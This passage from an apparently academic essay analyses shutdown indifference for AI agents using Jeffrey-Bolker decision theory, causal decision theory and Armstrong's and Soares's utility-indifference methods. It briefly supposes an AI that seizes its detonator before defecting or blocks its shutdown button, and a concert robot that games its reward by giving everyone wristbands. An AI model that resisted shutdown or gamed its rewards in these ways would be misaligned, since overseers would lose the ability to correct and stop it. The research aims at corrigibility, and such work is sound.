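An agent can also be indifferent to shutdown given each act without being indifferent overall. Suppose an agent does its task either well, with desirability 1, or badly, with desirability −1, and shutdown changes neither value. Its operators tend to switch it off when the task has gone well. The probability is 0.4 that it does well and is shut down, 0.1 that it does well and keeps running, 0.1 that it does badly and is shut down, and 0.4 that it does badly and keeps running. Then V(S) = (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1)) / 0.5 = 0.6, and V(not-S) = −0.6. The agent prefers shutdown overall because shutdown is a sign of good work. Someone worried about agents that value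 shutdown for its own sake would presumably accept this agent, so for that purpose overall indifference is the wrong condition to require.

### How likely the agent thinks shutdown is

The probability of shutdown in representation c is

P_c(S) = P(S)(1 + cV(S)).

If the agent is exactly indifferent to shutdown, V(S) is 0, so the factor cV(S) + 1 equals 1 and S has the same probability in every representation. Broome notes this for all propositions ranked equal to T. The result doesn't depend on setting V(T) to 0. In the general form of Bolker's theorem, the new probability of S is cQ(S) + dP(S). If S is ranked equal to T, then Q(S) = P(S)V(T), so the new probability is P(S)[cV(T) + d], and the theorem requires cV(T) + d to equal 1.

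The button agent shows how much can change underneath a fixed total. At c = 0.2, its probability of leaving the button alone and shutting down is 0.42, and its probability of trying to block the button and shutting down is 0.08. At c = −0.4, these are 0.06 and 0.44. Both pairs sum to 0.5, so the agent definitely considers shutdown exactly as likely as not. (Whether it expects its own act to change that likelihood is a separate matter.)

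Broome considers a group whose members all obey Bolker's axioms, and whose collective preferences also obey them and respect the members' unanimous preferences. Given a mild assumption that the members' preferences are independent of one another, he proves that they must all agree about the probability of any proposition that everyone finds neutral. They can assign different probabilities to other propositions, and a change of representation sometimes removes those disagreements. But a neutral proposition has the same probability in every representation. So if two agents are both indifferent to shutdown, and one gives it probability 0.5 while the other gives it 0.1, no change of representation can remove their disagreement.

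For an agent that isn't exactly indifferent to shutdown, every change in c changes the probability of shutdown. So an agent's preferences fix how likely it thinks shutdown is only if it is indifferent to shutdown or its desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. This is a limitation because we surely most want to know how likely shutdown seems to agents that do care about it.

For the project agent, P_c(S) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5c) = 1/2 − c/4. As c increases between −1 and 1, this probability falls from just under 0.75 to just over 0.25. The statement "The agent thinks it will more likely than not shut down" is therefore true when c is negative and false otherwise.

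Some weaker claims hold in every representation. In each one, the project agent's probability of shutdown is above 0.25 and its probability of idling and continuing to run, a neutral proposition, is exactly 0.25. So the agent definitely considers shutdown more likely. Joyce calls the ordering given by such comparisons the agent's manifest confidence ranking, where X ranks at least as high as Y if X is at least as probable in every representation. An observer who knew all the agent's preferences could work out this ranking. Neutral propositions have the same probability in every representation, so one can use them to bound the probabilities of other propositions. But the bounds may be wide, and the project agent's preferences between propositions don't determine whether it considers shutdown more likely than idling, whose probability is always 0.5.

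### How bad shutdown is

How far shutdown lies below neutral, compared with how far continued running lies above it, depends on the representation. At c = 0, the project agent's desirabilities for shutdown and continued running are −0.5 and 0.5, which would make shutdown as bad for this agent as continued running is good. At c = 0.5, they are −1 and 0.6, so shutdown is farther from neutral than continued running is.

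Probability and strength are linked here by a simple equation. Since T has desirability 0, P(S)V(S) + P(not-S)V(not-S) = 0, and therefore

−V(S)/V(not-S) = P(not-S)/P(S).

Shutdown is as bad as continued running is good exactly when the two are equally probable. At c = 0.5, for example, shutdown is 5/3 as bad as running is good, and running is 5/3 as probable as shutdown. Over the whole range of c, the ratio runs from 1/3 to 3. An observer who can't tell how likely the agent considers shutdown can't tell how bad it considers shutdown either, because for this pair of propositions the two questions have a single answer. (For some agents the whole range lies on one side of 1, and then the claim of equal strength is definitely false.)

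This may seem to prove too much, since utilities would presumably be no use in decisions if they carried no information about strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative theories of rational choice makes that point with the example of a walker who thinks rain has probability 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

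The example shows that how much the walker minds getting wet matters when the probabilities are fixed. If we also raise the probability of rain to 0.75, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, and taking it is the better choice again. The walker minds getting wet less than before but thinks it more likely. Jeffrey's theory allows us to adjust utilities and probabilities together, and preferences determine only their combination.

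A commenter on *probability is real and value is complex*, the essay that presents Garrabrant's picture of preferences as arrows, points to a practical example of this in finance, the risk-neutral measure, which is a set of adjusted probabilities that traders use to price derivatives. An investor who pays to avoid losses can be described as disliking risk, or as neutral about risk but assigning unusually high probabilities to bad outcomes. Both descriptions fit the same trades.

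### Whether exact ties matter

The positive results so far mostly concern exact indifference. In a real system, the desirabilities of shutdown and continued running would hardly ever be exactly equal. The statement "the agent is exactly indifferent" would still have a definite truth value, but it would nearly always be false, and knowing this would be of little use.

The button agent's tie is fragile because it exists only where 0.3 × 2 happens to cancel 0.2 × (−3). If the agent learns something that moves one percentage point of probability from "tries to block the button and keeps running" to "leaves the button alone and shuts down", V(S) rises to about 0.04 and V(not-S) falls to about −0.02, so the agent now prefers shutdown. An agent that is learning changes its probabilities all the time, so a tie that depends on good and bad cases cancelling out is unlikely to last.

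The project agent's two idle rows are tied for a different reason. If the agent idles, nothing it cares about depends on whether it shuts down. As long as every part of both rows has the same desirability, moving probability around within them does not break the tie. To get a tie that survives learning, we should therefore require indifference given each act, and also given anything else the agent cares about, such as whether it has saved its work. These requirements are definite, and each is harder to meet than the one before.

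Frank Ramsey, whose work on belief and desire in the 1920s preceded Savage's and Jeffrey's, built a method of measurement on propositions with this more robust property. He called a proposition ethically neutral if its truth makes no difference to the value of a world that is otherwise the same. An observer who sees only an agent's choices has to separate the effects of its beliefs from those of its desires. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey solves this problem by using preferences between conditional prospects ("if it's hot, this, and if not, that") to identify ethically neutral propositions. Bolker's impartiality axiom also starts from a tie. Ties are therefore useful in decision theory, and Bolker's axioms guarantee many of them.

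An agent is probably exactly indifferent between some propositions, but that doesn't guarantee that it is indifferent to shutdown. Exact indifference between "the agent shuts down" and "the agent keeps running" seems unlikely unless someone has designed the agent that way. Most people who hope for indifference would probably settle for an agent that is nearly indifferent, one that wouldn't sacrifice much to influence its own shutdown. But near-indifference, in its most natural form, can hold in one representation and fail in another, unlike exact indifference.

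### Near indifference

The natural way to define near-indifference is as a small gap between V(not-S) and V(S). For the project agent, the gap is 1 at c = 0, 1.6 at c = 0.5 and about 0.53 at c = −0.5, and it shrinks towards 0 as c approaches −1. These figures depend on Joyce's convention of keeping the best outcome at 1. If we kept the worst outcome at −1 instead, the gap would shrink towards 0 as c approached 1.

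On a temperature scale, dividing one difference by another gets rid of the arbitrary unit. It is not enough here. Take the gap as a fraction of the whole distance from the agent's worst outcome to its best. For the project agent this fraction is

(1 − c²) / (2 − c²/2),

which is 50% at c = 0, 40% at c = 0.5 and also at c = −0.5, and about 1.3% at c = 0.99. In the last of these representations, the interrupted project has a probability of 0.0025 and a desirability of −199, and beside such a disaster the gap between shutdown and continued running looks trivial. Anyone who defined near indifference as a gap of less than 2% of the range would find the project agent nearly indifferent in one representation and far from it in another, with no difference in its preferences.

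The rotation in *probability is real and value is complex* has the same effect. Before the rotation, the traveller's two paths differ in desirability by 2 in Left World and by 1 in Right World, so the choice of path matters twice as much in Left World. After the rotation, the differences are 4 and about 1.45, so the choice matters 2.75 times as much in Left World.

### The cross-ratio

Three desirabilities are too few for a definite measure of distance, but four are enough. Write s for V(S), r for V(not-S), M for the desirability of the agent's best outcome and m for that of its worst. The quantity

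K = (r − s)(M − m) / [(M − s)(r − m)]

is a cross-ratio, a number that geometers have long used because it stays the same under fractional linear transformations. The proof takes one step. Changing c multiplies the difference between desirabilities x and y by (1 + c)/[(1 + cx)(1 + cy)]. Each of the four desirabilities occurs once in the top of K and once in the bottom, so all the factors cancel.

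| | r | s | M | m | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | (1 × 2)/(1.5 × 1.5) = 8/9 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | −3 | (1.6 × 4)/(2 × 3.6) = 8/9 |
| c = −0.5 | 1/3 | −0.2 | 1 | −1/3 | (8/15 × 4/3)/(1.2 × 2/3) = 8/9 |

If the agent prefers running to shutdown, K lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the agent is indifferent between them, and reaches 1 if continued running is as good as the best outcome or shutdown is as bad as the worst. According to the *cross ratio* entry in nLab, a mathematics wiki, if three of the four points are sent to infinity, 0 and 1, the cross-ratio is where the fourth lands. In our case, as c approaches 1, the utility of the worst outcome goes to minus infinity, and that of continued running ends up 8/9 of the way from shutdown to the best outcome.

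K also has a meaning in terms of belief. The odds of shutdown, P_c(S)/P_c(not-S), are the starting odds times (1 + cs)/(1 + cr). At the lower end of the range, c = −1/M, this factor is (M − s)/(M − r). At the upper end, c = −1/m, it is (s − m)/(r − m). Dividing the first by the second gives

(M − s)(r − m) / [(M − r)(s − m)] = 1/(1 − K).

So the odds of shutdown can be up to 1/(1 − K) times larger in one representation than in another. For the project agent this factor is 9, which matches the range of its odds, from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 1. If K were 0.01, the odds would vary by only about 1%. When an agent is close to indifferent by this measure, its preferences almost determine how likely it thinks shutdown is, and at exact indifference they determine it completely.

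A small K is still weaker evidence of harmlessness than it looks, because K depends on what the best and worst outcomes are. Suppose the row "idles and shuts down" contains two tiny, equally probable parts, one with desirability 100 and the other −100. They cancel, so every number in the project agent's original table stays the same. But M is now 100 and m is −100, so K falls from 8/9 to about 0.02. The agent's preference for running over shutdown hasn't weakened in any way that would matter from day to day. It is only small compared with the gap between two very improbable outcomes. For the same reason, equal values of K wouldn't show that two agents mind shutdown equally, since each agent's K uses its own extremes.

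The cross-ratio still has a definite value with less extreme reference points, such as gaining or losing an hour of computing time, but it no longer gives the range of the odds. No choice of reference points gives an absolute amount by which the agent prefers running to shutdown.

A simpler measure, which mixes probability with desirability, is the product P(X)V(X), which Bolker calls the value of X. Changing c multiplies every value by the same factor, so the ratio between two values is definite. For the project agent, continued running and the completed project both have a value of 0.25 at c = 0 and 0.375 at c = 0.5, so their ratio is 1 in both cases. But a small value for shutdown might mean that the agent hardly minds shutdown, or that it minds very much and considers shutdown very unlikely. The ratio is definite only because it does not separate these two possibilities, whereas a claim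 of near indifference is supposed to assert the first.

For practical purposes, it may be best to avoid numbers and bracket shutdown between things people understand. Suppose an agent ranks gaining a minute of computing time above continued running, continued running above shutdown, and shutdown above losing a minute of computing time. All of this is a matter of order, so it holds in every representation, and it limits the agent's preference about shutdown to something less than the difference between gaining and losing a minute. Whether that is small depends on how much the agent cares about minutes. Still, minutes are the same for everyone, and units of desirability aren't. (Such comparisons could also help to tell near indifference from a preferential gap, which Bolker's axioms exclude.)

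The verdicts on the different readings are as follows, for agents whose desirabilities have limits.

| Statement about the agent | Definite? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks shutdown and continued running level | Yes | A tie is part of the ranking |
| It ranks them level given each act | Yes | Each tie is part of the ranking |
| It gives shutdown a particular probability | Only if it is exactly indifferent | Changing c multiplies the probability by 1 + cV(S); for the project agent it can be anything between 0.25 and 0.75 |
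| It finds shutdown as bad as continued running is good | Not in general | This is true only where the two are equally probable |
| The gap in desirability is small, by itself or as a share of the range | Not in general | For the project agent the share is 50% at c = 0 and 1.3% at c = 0.99 |
| The cross-ratio with its best and worst outcomes is small | Yes | The factors containing c cancel; for the project agent it is always 8/9 |
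| It ranks both between two named propositions | Yes | Only order matters |

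## Whether an act changes the chance of shutdown, and how causal decision theory ranks the acts

Designers mostly worry about what an agent might do about its own shutdown. Like Thornley, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that the agent neither try to block its shutdown nor force it. To check this condition, we need to know both whether the agent is indifferent between shutdown and continued running and which of its acts it expects to make shutdown more or less likely. The second depends on the agent's probabilities.

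The same question arises for a theorem of Thornley's about the choice between leaving the button alone, preventing a press and causing one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates the theorem, using the agent's own estimate of the chance of a press after each act. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on what else is on offer, and concern only the prospects that an act leads to, not the tampering itself. If such an agent prefers its prospects without a press to its prospects with one, it will reliably choose to prevent a press. The theorem takes as given which act prevents a press, but an observer who knows only the agent's preferences between propositions may be unable to tell which act that is.

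Engineers could measure from outside how much an act changes the chance of a press, and their result wouldn't depend on c. But an agent that cuts a cable with no idea what it is for hasn't attempted to block anything, so the designers' condition is at least partly about what the agent believes.

### How likely shutdown is, given an act

The probability of shutdown given an act A is P(S and A)/P(A). A change of representation multiplies the numerator by 1 + cV(S and A) and the denominator by 1 + cV(A), so

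P_c(S given A) = P(S given A) × (1 + cV(S and A)) / (1 + cV(A)).

For the project agent, starting the project has desirability 0, and starting it and then shutting down has desirability −1. The probability of shutdown given the project is therefore 0.5 × (1 − c), which is 0.5 at c = 0, 0.25 at c = 0.5 and 0.75 at c = −0.5. The probability of shutdown given idling is always 0.5, because both idle rows are neutral. So by the agent's probabilities, starting the project rather than idling makes shutdown more likely at c = −0.5, makes it less likely at c = 0.5, and makes no difference at c = 0. The agent is indifferent between starting and idling in all three cases.

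The button agent is a more worrying case. At c = 0 it expects shutdown with probability 0.75 if it leaves the button alone and 0.33 if it tries to block it. At c = −0.4 these probabilities are about 0.19 and 0.65, so the agent would expect the supposed block to bring shutdown on, and at c = −0.2 they are both 0.5. Yet its overall probability of shutdown is always 0.5, so we can know exactly how likely an agent thinks shutdown is and still not know whether it expects a given act to raise or lower that probability. (Strictly, we should describe the act in neutral terms, such as "cuts the cable", since "tries to block" already attributes a belief to the agent.)

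The problem disappears if the agent is indifferent to shutdown given each act. By averaging, "A and S" then ranks level with A, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal and P_c(S given A) is the same in every representation. The agent's preferences therefore determine which acts it thinks make shutdown more likely, and by how much. Unfortunately, these are also the agents we would worry about least, because once they have chosen an act, they don't care whether they shut down.

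For other agents we can bound the uncertainty, because the argument that bounded the odds of shutdown also works within a single act. The odds of shutdown given A can be up to 1/(1 − K) times larger in one representation than in another, where K is now the cross-ratio of "A and not-S" and "A and S" with the agent's best and worst outcomes. For starting the project, K is 1 and there is no bound. But suppose the interrupted and finished projects had desirabilities of only −0.1 and 0.1, while some rare outcomes still had −1 and 1. Then the probability of shutdown given the project would stay between 0.45 and 0.55. If the probability given idling were 0.2, the agent would definitely think that starting made shutdown more likely, even though it wasn't indifferent to shutdown.

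### The causal ranking of the two acts

So far "makes shutdown more likely" has meant only that the act is evidence of shutdown. Suppose the operators fixed a shutdown timetable last week, and the agent knows it can't change the timetable. Starting the project might still be evidence about what the timetable contains, perhaps because the operators forecast what the agent would do and planned around it. Only evidential decision theory counts such evidence for or against an act.

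The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* gives several versions of the causal rule. In the one due to David Lewis, which closely resembles Brian Skyrms's, we divide the possibilities according to factors outside the agent's influence, K₁, K₂ and so on, and score an act by

U(A) = P(K₁)V(A and K₁) + P(K₂)V(A and K₂) + …

The only such factor that matters here is whether the timetable includes a shutdown, so S and not-S can serve as K₁ and K₂. At c = 0, starting the project scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. At c = 0.5 it scores 0.375 × (−3) + 0.625 × 1 = −0.5, and at c = −0.5 it scores 0.625 × (−1/3) + 0.375 × 1, or about 0.17. Idling always scores 0.

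| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Probability of shutdown given the project | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Evidential score of the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal score of the project | 0 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| Either score of idling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the causal rule, the agent should idle at c = 0.5, start the project at c = −0.5, and may do either at c = 0. For any c in the range, the project's causal score is −c/(2(1 − c)), so which act the rule favors depends only on the sign of c.

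The evidential score uses the probabilities of shutdown given the project, which adjust to offset each change in desirability. At c = 0.5, the score is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. This stability is expected, because the evidential ranking of acts is part of the ranking of propositions we started with. The causal rule instead uses the overall probability of shutdown, which changes less. At c = 0.5, the probability of shutdown is 0.25 given the project but 0.375 overall. The causal score uses the higher figure, so it drops below 0. At c = −0.5, shutdown is more likely given the project than overall, so using the overall probability raises the causal score above 0.

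The problem arises when an act is correlated with shutdown but doesn't influence it. If starting the project caused the shutdown probabilities in the table's second row, the causal rule would use those probabilities too, and the project would score 0 in every representation.

Some causal verdicts don't depend on c even when the act is only a sign. *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) considers a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer and that smoking itself is harmless. With the paper's numbers, smoking has a news value of about −738 and refraining about −260, so the evidential rule favours refraining. But smoking is worth about −843 and refraining −845 if the smoker has the gene, and about −153 and −155 if not. Smoking is better by 2 in both cases, so the causal rule favours it however likely the gene is. This verdict doesn't depend on c because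 it requires only that smoking rank above refraining in each state, and every representation keeps that order.

The project agent has no such option. Starting is worse than idling if a shutdown is due and better if it isn't, so the causal verdict depends on how likely shutdown is and how bad an interrupted project would be. Fixing the probability of shutdown would not be enough to fix the verdict. Suppose the button agent's button is disconnected and a timetable determines whether the agent is shut down. Shutdown then has probability 0.5 in every representation, but the ranking of the acts still varies. At c = −0.4, leaving the button alone scores 2.54 and trying to block it scores 0.09. At c = 0 both score −1, and at c = 0.2 the scores are −11.1 and −4, which reverses the ranking. The ranking changes because the desirabilities of the four outcomes change, even though the probability of shutdown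 does not.

If an agent is indifferent to shutdown given each act, its causal and evidential scores for the acts agree in every representation. For each act A, "A and S" and "A and not-S" rank equally with A, so any weighted average of their values equals V(A).

In general, though, a causal decision theorist needs to know which probabilities are the agent's own, and needs desirabilities that are fixed up to the choice of zero and unit. An agent can have a perfectly good opinion about how likely shutdown is even when its preferences leave c open, so it would be odd for a causal decision theorist to reply that there is then no fact about what the agent should do. An evidential decision theorist can avoid the issue, since Bolker's theorem supports their ranking of acts without settling c. Joyce acknowledged in 1999 that the lack of an adequate representation theorem had always been causal decision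 theory's main foundational weakness.

### Gibbard's and Armendt's foundations

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Bolker's axioms can't be applied directly to causal preferences to get probabilities that fit an agent's causal ranking of its acts, because causal preferences can violate the impartiality axiom. His example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The agent can't affect the contents now, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

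Armendt adds a very unlikely windfall of $1,000, unrelated to the game. Suppose the predictor foresaw one box. Taking both boxes without the windfall and taking one box with it each bring in $1,001,000, so the agent is indifferent between them. Armendt thinks the agent stays indifferent when we join each, by "or", to the proposition that the predictor foresaw two boxes. Impartiality then requires indifference when we join each to any other proposition incompatible with both. One such proposition is "the predictor foresaw one box, the agent takes one box, and there is no windfall". Joining it to the first option gives "the predictor foresaw one box and there is no windfall", and joining it to the second gives "the predictor foresaw one box and the agent takes one box". The agent prefers the first disjunction because it leaves a fair chance of taking both boxes and getting the extra $1,000,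 while in the second the extra $1,000 depends on the windfall.

The weak step is the tie between the earlier pair of disjunctions, which Armendt supports only by saying that he sees no reason to doubt it. It isn't obvious what it means to have a causal preference about a disjunction that mixes the agent's acts with someone else's predictions. Still, the example gives a causal decision theorist good reason not to adopt Bolker's theorem unchanged, and Armendt had no replacement to offer at the time.

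Gibbard's *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility* (1986) builds instead on Savage's theorem, giving conditions under which a table of acts and states yields causal expected utility. As Joyce presents the approach, it adds two conditions on the agent's beliefs. The agent must be certain that none of its acts would affect which state obtains, and it must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect it cares about. In the timetable case, it would have to be sure that starting the project can't alter the timetable and that a scheduled shutdown would interrupt the project.

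These conditions are about beliefs, so Gibbard no longer derives everything from preferences. Joyce considers this quite appropriate, but he objects to the reliance on Savage. Savage's theorem requires acts that yield the same outcome in every state. His formula works only if the states and acts together settle everything the agent cares about, and real decisions are seldom described in that much detail.

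Armendt's own foundation, from 1986, uses conditional preferences, such as the agent's preference for starting the project on the hypothesis that a shutdown is due. This differs from its preference for the conjunction, in which it starts the project and a shutdown is due. Armendt points out that someone may strongly prefer having medical insurance, on the hypothesis that they are in hospital, to being in hospital, on the hypothesis that they have insurance, though the conjunction is the same. Using axioms from the economist Peter Fishburn, he obtains unique probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

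His theory also provides a test for whether an act is a misleading sign. The agent compares the act's value with its value on the hypothesis that the agent performs it. In the timetable example at c = 0.5, starting the project is worth −0.5, but on the hypothesis that the agent starts it, it is worth 0, because the hypothesis brings good news about the timetable. If we already suppose that a shutdown is due, adding the hypothesis that the agent starts the project doesn't change the value of starting it. Armendt uses this kind of indifference to identify the right states for the causal formula, so a modeller can look for them in the agent's preferences without first having a theory of causation.

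Joyce doubts that this test captures causation, because he finds it hard to see how such indifferences reflect beliefs about what causes what. His more serious complaint is that Fishburn's axioms require acts that can offset any difference between two events, however large. He says, for example, that no act would make someone at least as happy with an asteroid destroying all life on earth in the next five minutes as with a thousand years of peace. Armendt himself had described the relevant axiom as a fairly strong structural condition.

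### Joyce's theorem for beliefs and preferences under a supposition

Joyce takes belief under a supposition and preference under a supposition as primitives. The agent can judge that X supposing C is at least as likely as Y supposing D, and it can also prefer the first to the second. The suppositions must include all the agent's available acts. These primitives allow two ways of supposing that the agent starts the project. We can suppose that it is in fact starting and ask what that indicates about the timetable, or we can suppose that it were to start, with the timetable left as it is. At c = 0.5, the probability of shutdown is 0.25 on the first supposition and 0.375 on the second.

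Joyce has seven axioms. When an agent supposes something it is already certain of, nothing must change, and under any supposition it must be certain of what it supposes. Under any single supposition, its beliefs must obey the laws of comparative probability, its preferences must obey Bolker's axioms, and its beliefs and preferences must fit together. The remaining axioms govern comparisons between different suppositions. The most important of these for decision theory is that a supposition can change beliefs but not basic desires, so a fully specified outcome is equally good whatever the agent supposes.

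From these axioms Joyce derives a probability and a desirability for every proposition under every supposition. The desirability is the average of the utilities of fully specified outcomes, weighted by the corresponding probabilities. The probabilities are unique, and the desirabilities and utilities are fixed except for a single choice of zero and unit, so the freedom that c represents is gone.

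The proof first treats each supposition separately. The agent's judgements of likelihood fix its probabilities, but each supposition has a desirability scale with its own zero and unit. Joyce then matches the scales at two points. For example, two propositions might have desirabilities 0 and 10 on the supposition that the agent starts the project, and rank level with propositions that have desirabilities 2 and 4, respectively, on the supposition that it idles. To match the scales, we multiply the second by 5 and then subtract 10. Joyce proves that the adjusted scales also correctly represent every other comparison between the two suppositions.

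The two scales have to overlap for this to work, or at least be linked by a chain of others that do. Joyce admits that the existence of a representation doesn't strictly require this, and he rules out exceptions by fiat because they would be very odd. He also assumes complete rankings to simplify the proof, though he thinks the theory should eventually do without them. (The project agent, as described, doesn't quite meet the axioms either. It would have to care about some detail while idling, because they don't allow it to be indifferent to everything under a supposition.)

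The theorem supports both evidential and causal decision theory. Desirability under a supposition is evidential if a further axiom makes supposing work like ordinary conditional probability, and causal if the agent's judgements under a supposition express its beliefs about what its acts would bring about. In 2000, Joyce wrote the two theories' rules in the same form: the agent should choose the act with the highest desirability on the supposition that it performs that act. On this view, causal and evidential theorists agree about what value is and disagree only about the kind of supposition an agent should use to evaluate an act.

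The common form also removes a defect of the simple causal formula, which gives the right answer only for suitably chosen states. According to *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis noticed that if each state is a set of equally good worlds, the formula gives every act the same score. In Joyce's version, an act's score doesn't depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and he argues that only Jeffrey's averaging equation, applied under a supposition, can achieve this. Evidential theorists also gain a way to compare acts that have probability zero. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent that is certain it won't touch its button can't compare cutting the cable with jamming the switch, but in Joyce's theory it can suppose each in turn and compare them.

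Joyce gets uniqueness by taking an agent's beliefs, including its causal beliefs, as an input. So to apply the causal rule to the project agent on his approach, one has to find out how likely the agent takes things to be as well as what it prefers. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, instead start from an agent's preferences over interventions. They represent the world as a set of variables linked by equations, and show that the agent's causal model can be recovered from these preferences if they obey certain axioms.

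If the agent believes the timetable is fixed, shutdown is equally likely whether we suppose that the agent were to start the project or to idle. But that probability could still be 0.5, 0.375 or 0.625, and the causal rule gives a single answer about whether to start only once the agent's other judgements of likelihood settle which it is.

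## Making an agent indifferent by adding compensation to its utility

If an agent prefers continued running to shutdown, its designers may want to make it indifferent by creating a tie between the two in its ranking. The best-known method, utility indifference, adds a number to the agent's utility for shutdown. To calculate that number, designers need the agent's probabilities and utilities, which its preferences between propositions don't uniquely determine.

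### Armstrong's proposal

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator before doing anything suspicious. But if it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to do so, since a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail. The proposal is meant for an AI whose utility function is too complicated for its designers to follow. If they could find the utility of successful defection inside the AI, they would do better to make it very low than to set the utility of destruction equal to it.

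Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, with outcome 1 or 0, and suppose outcome 1 almost always sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share a particular history up to the measurement, and call this set E. It divides into E₁, where the outcome is 1, and E₀, where it is 0. Let u be the AI's utility function and U(E₁) its expected utility given that the actual world is in E₁. The new utility function v is

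- v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) for every world w in E₁, and
- v(w) = u(w) for every other world.

If we average v over E₁, the two U(E₁) terms cancel and leave U(E₀), so the AI now values both outcomes equally. This holds whatever has happened before the measurement, because the calculation is repeated for each history. U(E₁) is Jeffrey's desirability of E₁, so Armstrong's definition of indifference, U(E₁) = U(E₀), means that the two outcomes are tied in Jeffrey's sense. The formula for v is one way to produce such a tie.

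A quantum measurement is suitable because the probabilities of its outcomes stay constant whatever the AI does. This also prevents the AI from becoming certain of outcome 1 in advance, in which case it would have to divide zero by zero to compute U(E₀).

The method changes the AI's values but not its beliefs. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, prefers this to convincing the AI that nobody will ever press its off-button, because false beliefs in a very intelligent system could have unpredictable effects. But the modified AI still acts as if it thought shutdown impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove more generally that an agent that cannot influence an event behaves the same whether it gives the event zero probability or considers it possible but receives a fixed reward whenever it happens.

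### The version for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues adapted the method to an agent that takes a first action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂. U_N is the utility function for its ordinary work and U_S the one that rewards shutting down. With o for the observation, the combined function is

- U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses, and
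- U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N given no press; a₁] − E[U_S given a press; a₁].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. The designers may not know these expectations when they build the agent, and the expectations can change greatly while it runs. For example, an agent that wins the lottery then has much more to lose from shutdown. In a longer problem, f therefore needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, much as Armstrong's correction does.

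The designer must also calculate the compensation from the agent's own expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designer should use the agent's model. Compensation based on better information would not balance the agent's actual expectations.

Their example is a robot that hands out age wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. A robot that maximizes its total reward gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. To stop this, the designers add a corrective reward when the robot changes jobs from R, the reward for checking ages, to R′, the reward for serving drinks:

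C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most reward the robot could still expect from R, and V(R′) is the reward it expects from R′. The correction cancels the future reward from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* treats all indifference methods as adding a reward equal to the difference between two expected values, as the agent itself values them.

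### Three payments for the project agent

Suppose a designer knows all of the project agent's preferences between propositions and nothing else about it. The agent prefers continued running to shutdown, and the designer wants to make it indifferent between them by adding compensation to its utility. In the simplest version, the designer adds the same amount, V_c(not-S) − V_c(S), to the utility of every shutdown outcome and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The amount is 1 at c = 0, 1.6 at c = 0.5 and 8/15 at c = −0.5.

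| After compensation | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the project and shuts down | 0 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Starts the project and keeps running | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idles and shuts down | 1 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Idles and keeps running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Continued running | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Starting the project | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Idling | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

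Shutdown and continued running tie in every column, so the method has worked each time. But the first agent is indifferent between starting the project and idling, the second would rather idle, and the third would rather start the project. All three come from the same original preferences, but no change of representation can turn one into another, because they rank the two acts differently. The instruction "make this agent indifferent by compensating it for shutdown" is therefore incomplete, as it doesn't determine which of the three agents results.

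The two acts differ in desirability after compensation because the compensation is added only if the agent shuts down. Both acts had desirability 0 before, so each now has a desirability equal to the compensation times the probability of shutdown given that act. At c = 0.5 these probabilities are 0.25 for the project and 0.5 for idling, which gives desirabilities of 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. At c = −0.5 shutdown is more likely given the project than given idling, so compensation raises the project's desirability more.

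This would not happen in a theory that fixes utility except for its zero and unit. If we doubled all the utilities, the compensation would double too, and the resulting agent's preferences would be the same. But changing c stretches some parts of the scale more than others. At c = 0, compensation raises the interrupted project exactly to neutral, the old level of idling. At c = 0.5, compensation leaves the project far below neutral, and at c = −0.5, it raises the project above neutral. The result depends on c because the construction adds amounts of utility, which preferences between propositions don't fix.

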